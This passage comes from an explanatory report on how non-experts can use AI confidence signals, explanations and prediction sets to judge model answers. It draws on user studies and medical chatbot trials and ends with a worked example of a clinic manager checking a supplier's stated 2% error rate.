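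Some questions never get an answer, such as what would have happened without a tax change. Researchers could see whether the gap between the two error rates widens the longer an answer takes to arrive. They could also calibrate a system on questions that a nurse can mark, then test it on questions that need a pharmacist, and then a specialist in a single disease. If the gap stayed the same as the wait and the required expertise increased, an overseer would have some reason to apply the measured error rate to questions a little beyond those tested. If the gap grew steadily, the trend would at least suggest how much to add to the error rate for questions beyond the tested range.

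## Whether a non-expert can use the signals

Even an error rate that carries over to new questions is useful only if it helps someone make better decisions, and researchers disagree about how often it does. Some expect people to benefit from a sound signal if it is clear. Others think that people often misread such signals or act on them badly, and that researchers therefore have to test each signal with the people who will use it.

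### How people extend one answer to other questions

Most users never see a confidence score. They try a model on a few questions and guess from the results what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports 18,972 such guesses about questions from 79 tasks. Each person estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate.

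For most random pairs of questions, seeing how a model answered one didn't change anyone's estimate of whether it would get the other right, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where it probably would. People's revisions followed patterns that BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, could pick up. It predicted which pairs would change people's estimates with an AUROC of 0.81, and it predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). But models' abilities don't follow the same patterns. For example, people became more confident that Llama-2-70B could do basic arithmetic after it correctly worked out an economic quantity, but it then got an arithmetic question wrong.

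This mismatch can make a better model do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models, to which we add numbers. Suppose a user has 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A answers all the arithmetic correctly and nothing else. Model B answers the arithmetic and the multivariable calculus correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which students usually learn before multivariable calculus. B is right on every question that A gets right, and on 100 more.

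After trying A, the user correctly concludes that it can only do arithmetic, gives it the 100 arithmetic questions and gets no wrong answers. After seeing B solve some advanced calculus, the user concludes that it can do any mathematics and gives it all 300 questions, but a third of its answers are wrong.

B still gives the user twice as many right answers as A. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one does *c* worth of harm, the user gains 100 from A and 200 − 100*c* from B, so B is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. A user who knew about the gap in B's ability would get 200 right answers and no errors from B.

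Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible whenever one model is right on everything another gets right, unless one of them is always right or always wrong. The reversal requires only that a user give the weaker model questions it can answer and the stronger model some questions it can't. The proof doesn't show how often real users do this.

The researchers scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' results. If *b* is the chance people give a model of answering a question correctly, the model scores *b* when it is right and α(1 − *b*) when it is wrong. The researchers divided each model's total by the highest possible score. The weight α is 1 for a user who relies on a model at 50% confidence and 99 for a user who requires 99%.

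GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at 99% (0.379), but scores at 99% differed little between models. The highest, from the much weaker Alpaca, was 0.392. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt that a model can answer the questions it gets wrong. These scores imply that people gave each model roughly a 60% chance of answering such questions correctly. The values of *b* also came from BERT's predictions, and all eight models are now old. The results are better evidence that people misjudge where models fail than that they misjudge the strongest models most.

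Surprising mistakes may put people off less than one might expect. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors. For some participants the errors were on the simplest diagrams, and for others on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success.

Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. They averaged $0.23 when the errors were on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they were on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. If the tool's success rate had stayed the same, a chance to use it would have been worth $0.45 after one error, $0.35 after three and $0.25 after five, so bids fell much less than the tool's record seemed to justify. That comparison is rough because participants had to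 write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have doubted that they could.

### What readers infer from a model's wording

A model's internal confidence can contain useful information that its text doesn't convey. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to read a model's answer and explanation, then estimate the chance that the answer was right. The questions covered academic subjects and general trivia, and most participants had no special knowledge of them.

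The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. The readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. On the academic questions, readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

The researchers then varied the explanations. Each began by stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and each of these versions came in three lengths. Readers were more confident in an answer when the model was described as surer. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence. An overseer therefore shouldn't take a detailed explanation as a sign that an answer is reliable.

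Steyvers and colleagues also simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the readers' estimates for explanations where the two agreed. These estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This is good evidence that a non-expert can use a confidence signal expressed in ordinary words.

However, readers' own answers to the academic questions didn't become more accurate. Across the experiments with these questions, readers chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Someone who correctly doubts an answer may still not know a better one. At the clinic, a warning helps a nurse only if a pharmacist is available to answer the question.

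People can also trust a system too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance. A nurse who refers every question to the pharmacist avoids the model's errors but gets no benefit from its correct answers.

### Explanations and probabilities

Developers often add an explanation or a probability to help people judge an AI's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested both on university students. In the first of its three studies, 27 students worked on puzzles that required finding the missing panel of a visual pattern. They were right 37% of the time on their own, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing an explanation, though the explanation made them more confident.

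The second study gave 100 students ten puzzles each. The researchers chose six puzzles that the AI got right and four that it got wrong, so anyone who always followed it would score 60%. Students without AI scored 25%, while the four groups that saw its answers averaged between 54% and 61%. Adding explanations, heatmaps of the important parts of the picture, or probabilities to the answer made no significant difference.

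Students who saw probabilities corrected 38% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 16% for those who saw a language model's explanations. The differences between the groups in correcting errors were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055). With 20 students in each group, the study can't show whether probabilities help people catch mistakes.

In the third study, ChatGPT-5 answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and was again right on six questions out of ten.

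| What students saw | Agreed with right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the students with AI explanations did better than the 60% they would have scored by always agreeing with the AI. The gain in overall accuracy was statistically significant. The paper also reports a significant difference in correcting errors, but it gives the same test statistic for both results, so one may be a copying mistake.

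One likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check an explanation against the text. Cohen and colleagues also suggest that explanations in words suit a verbal problem better than a visual one. But the two studies used different AI models and explanations, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. ChatGPT-5 also often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so its probabilities were a poor warning of error. The clinic's questions are less self-contained than the LSAT's, and a nurse can't tell from an explanation whether the maximum dose it mentions is out of date.

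Explaining how a system works may not help either. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write cover letters with an assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical sentences. Half watched a video on how to use it, and the other half also learned how it worked. The researchers expected the second group to catch more mistakes, but that group's letters contained more grammatical errors. Its members understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, which may have made them trust it too much. A pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite, so the effect needs a larger test.

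### Prediction sets in people's hands

A prediction set gives people a shortlist of answers, and its length indicates how uncertain the model is. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people can use both kinds of information. They recruited 450 people to recognise objects in photographs, judge the emotion in online comments, or classify names in sentences. One group had no help, another always saw the model's three most likely answers, and the third saw prediction sets of varying size with the same coverage as the lists of three.

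People with prediction sets were the most accurate on all three tasks. The sets contained 1.7 to 2.5 answers on average, so they left fewer wrong options to choose from. They helped most when they contained a single answer. Participants relied on the sets about as much as they should have. They chose an answer from the set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks, where the stated coverage was 94%, 92% and 98%.

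On two of the three tasks, though, the model's top answer alone was more accurate than people with prediction sets. In the emotion task, people with sets scored 59% and the model 67%. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites research showing that a person and an AI system together are more likely to outperform either one alone when the person is better at the task than the AI. A non-expert asking for advice is usually worse at the task than the AI. In the photograph task, sets also tended to lower people's accuracy on the kinds of object the model recognised badly, such as bandages and batteries.

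A larger experiment had more mixed results. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, recruited 600 people to label photographs. Some photographs were distorted, for instance by blur or artificial snow, to make them unlike the model's training data. On easy distorted images, people were right about 80% of the time with prediction sets and about 90% with the model's single most likely label. The table shows their accuracy on hard distorted images.

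| Help from the model | Images with smaller sets (average 30 labels) | Images with larger sets (average 91 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Most likely label | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Ten most likely labels | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

Prediction sets nearly doubled accuracy on the first group of images but made no difference on the second. They avoided the harm that the model's most likely label caused in both groups. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to show people no predictions when the set would be very large. The software could apply this rule by checking the set's size, so the user wouldn't have to interpret anything.

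Both experiments used tasks in which ordinary people could recognise the right label at least some of the time. A nurse choosing between possible doses may not be able to recognise the right one. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point to a related problem: the connection between a coverage guarantee and the decision someone has to make is often unclear. A list that contains the right dose 90% of the time doesn't indicate which dose to give, or how much more likely one is than another.

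### Patients who ask a chatbot

The strongest evidence that a capable system can fail to help its users comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems. The participants had to say what kind of care they would seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions they suspected. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

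When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than people without a model. Consultants in the earlier study likewise chose the wrong brand more often when they used GPT-4. People using the models chose the right kind of care less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the group without a model, while the models alone chose it 56.3% of the time on average.

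The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. Of 30 sampled conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. Users then missed many of the correct suggestions. The models offered about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. In the users' final answers, 39% of the conditions were correct, so users were only slightly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. The models also made mistakes. Two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

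An overseer could not have predicted these failures from the usual tests. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on relevant medical exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another language model, named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than people did. A deployed system's competence therefore depends on who types the question and who reads the answer.

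Bean and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, and today's models are much stronger. Better models may prompt users for missing symptoms and give clearer advice, which would address part of the problem. Newer trials measure somewhat different things. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 American app users to five versions of a symptom checker, but compared the systems' diagnoses with clinicians' diagnoses and did not examine what users decided to do.

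In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had 802 American adults prepare for medical appointments with a chatbot. Clinicians' assessments of the conversations were not significantly correlated with the patients' own. The researchers take this to mean that the two sets of assessments measure different qualities. This result also means an overseer can't use patients' satisfaction as evidence that the advice was medically sound.

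### A system with a stated error rate of 2%

Suppose a supplier offers the clinic a system for answering drug questions and says its error rate is 2%. The clinic's manager has no training in pharmacy or statistics but must decide whether nurses may rely on the system.

A non-expert can start by finding out what a reported accuracy figure describes. In the first puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, the researchers told students that the AI was about 76% accurate, a figure that combined the results of two models. One had scored 87.9% on a large set of test puzzles, and the other had solved 10 puzzles out of 16, or 62.5%. Neither model scored 76%, and a score of 10 out of 16 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 85%. A student would have learned this by asking which model the figure described and how many puzzles it had attempted, without needing to understand either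 model.

The manager can ask similar questions. The table gives one possible set of answers.

| Question | Supplier's answer | Consequence for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested it? | The supplier's own pharmacist | Someone independent should repeat part of the test |
| On which questions? | 1,000 past questions, of which it answered 600 about adults and 100 about children | The clinic can compare this mix with its own |
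| What happened to the other 300? | The system referred them to a pharmacist | The clinic needs someone to answer about 30% of questions |
| Which version and settings? | The version before the June update, with a drug database connected | The figure may not apply to the current version or to use without the database |
| How recently? | In March | The test includes no drugs approved since then |
| Who typed the questions? | Pharmacists, with full details | Nurses may leave out something important |

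The manager should also ask which questions the system got wrong. Suppose it made 6 errors on the 600 questions about adults and 8 on the 100 about children. That is 14 errors in 700 answers, or 2%, as the supplier stated. But the error rate was 1% for adults and 8% for children. If half the questions the system answers at this clinic are about children, the expected error rate is 4.5%. Because the test included only 100 questions about children, the true error rate for children could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

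The manager could send every question about a child to the pharmacist. The system would then answer 60% of the test questions with an error rate of 1%, and the upper bound on that rate would be just under 2%. Because the manager chose this rule after seeing the results, it may perform worse than these figures suggest. The supplier needs to test the current version anyway, so the manager can settle on the rule before that test and see whether it works as well on new questions.

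Building such a rule into the software is safer than asking nurses to judge each answer. In their second puzzle study, Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the results would have been if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was more than 10 points above the next one, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the same students deciding for themselves. The researchers used existing answers rather than running a separate trial, but the threshold was in place before they looked at the students' results. Nurses should still be free to refer more questions than the rule requires, since they may have information about the patient that the system lacks.

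The manager can also run a small test without knowing any pharmacology. Nurses enter 60 past questions about adults that the clinic's pharmacist has already answered, typing them as they normally would. The manager compares the system's doses with the recorded ones and sends any mismatches to the pharmacist. If the system answers all 60 correctly, its error rate is probably below about 5%. The test would almost certainly find at least one error if the true rate were 10%, but it is too small to confirm the supplier's figure. It would also show whether nurses leave out details that the system needs.

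### What the manager has to take on trust

The system's answers can match the pharmacist's recorded answers and still be wrong, because the pharmacist may have made the same mistake. Only someone who knows the current guidance can find such a mistake.

The manager also can't tell which differences between questions matter. Age is an obvious way to divide them, but a pharmacologist might say that kidney function matters more.

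Interpreting statistical guarantees also takes expertise. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians and regulators can misinterpret even a valid guarantee, because they may overlook that it depends on repeated recalibration or a large calibration set. The manager can ask how many questions the supplier calibrated on and how recently, but will probably need a statistician to interpret the answers.

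The manager can still choose carefully whom to trust. The manager could ask a pharmacist and a statistician who gain nothing from the sale to review the test separately and each say which questions the system should not answer. If the clinic's pharmacist thinks kidney patients need their own test and the supplier's pharmacist disagrees, the manager can't judge who is right, but can send questions about kidney patients to the clinic's pharmacist until someone has run that test.
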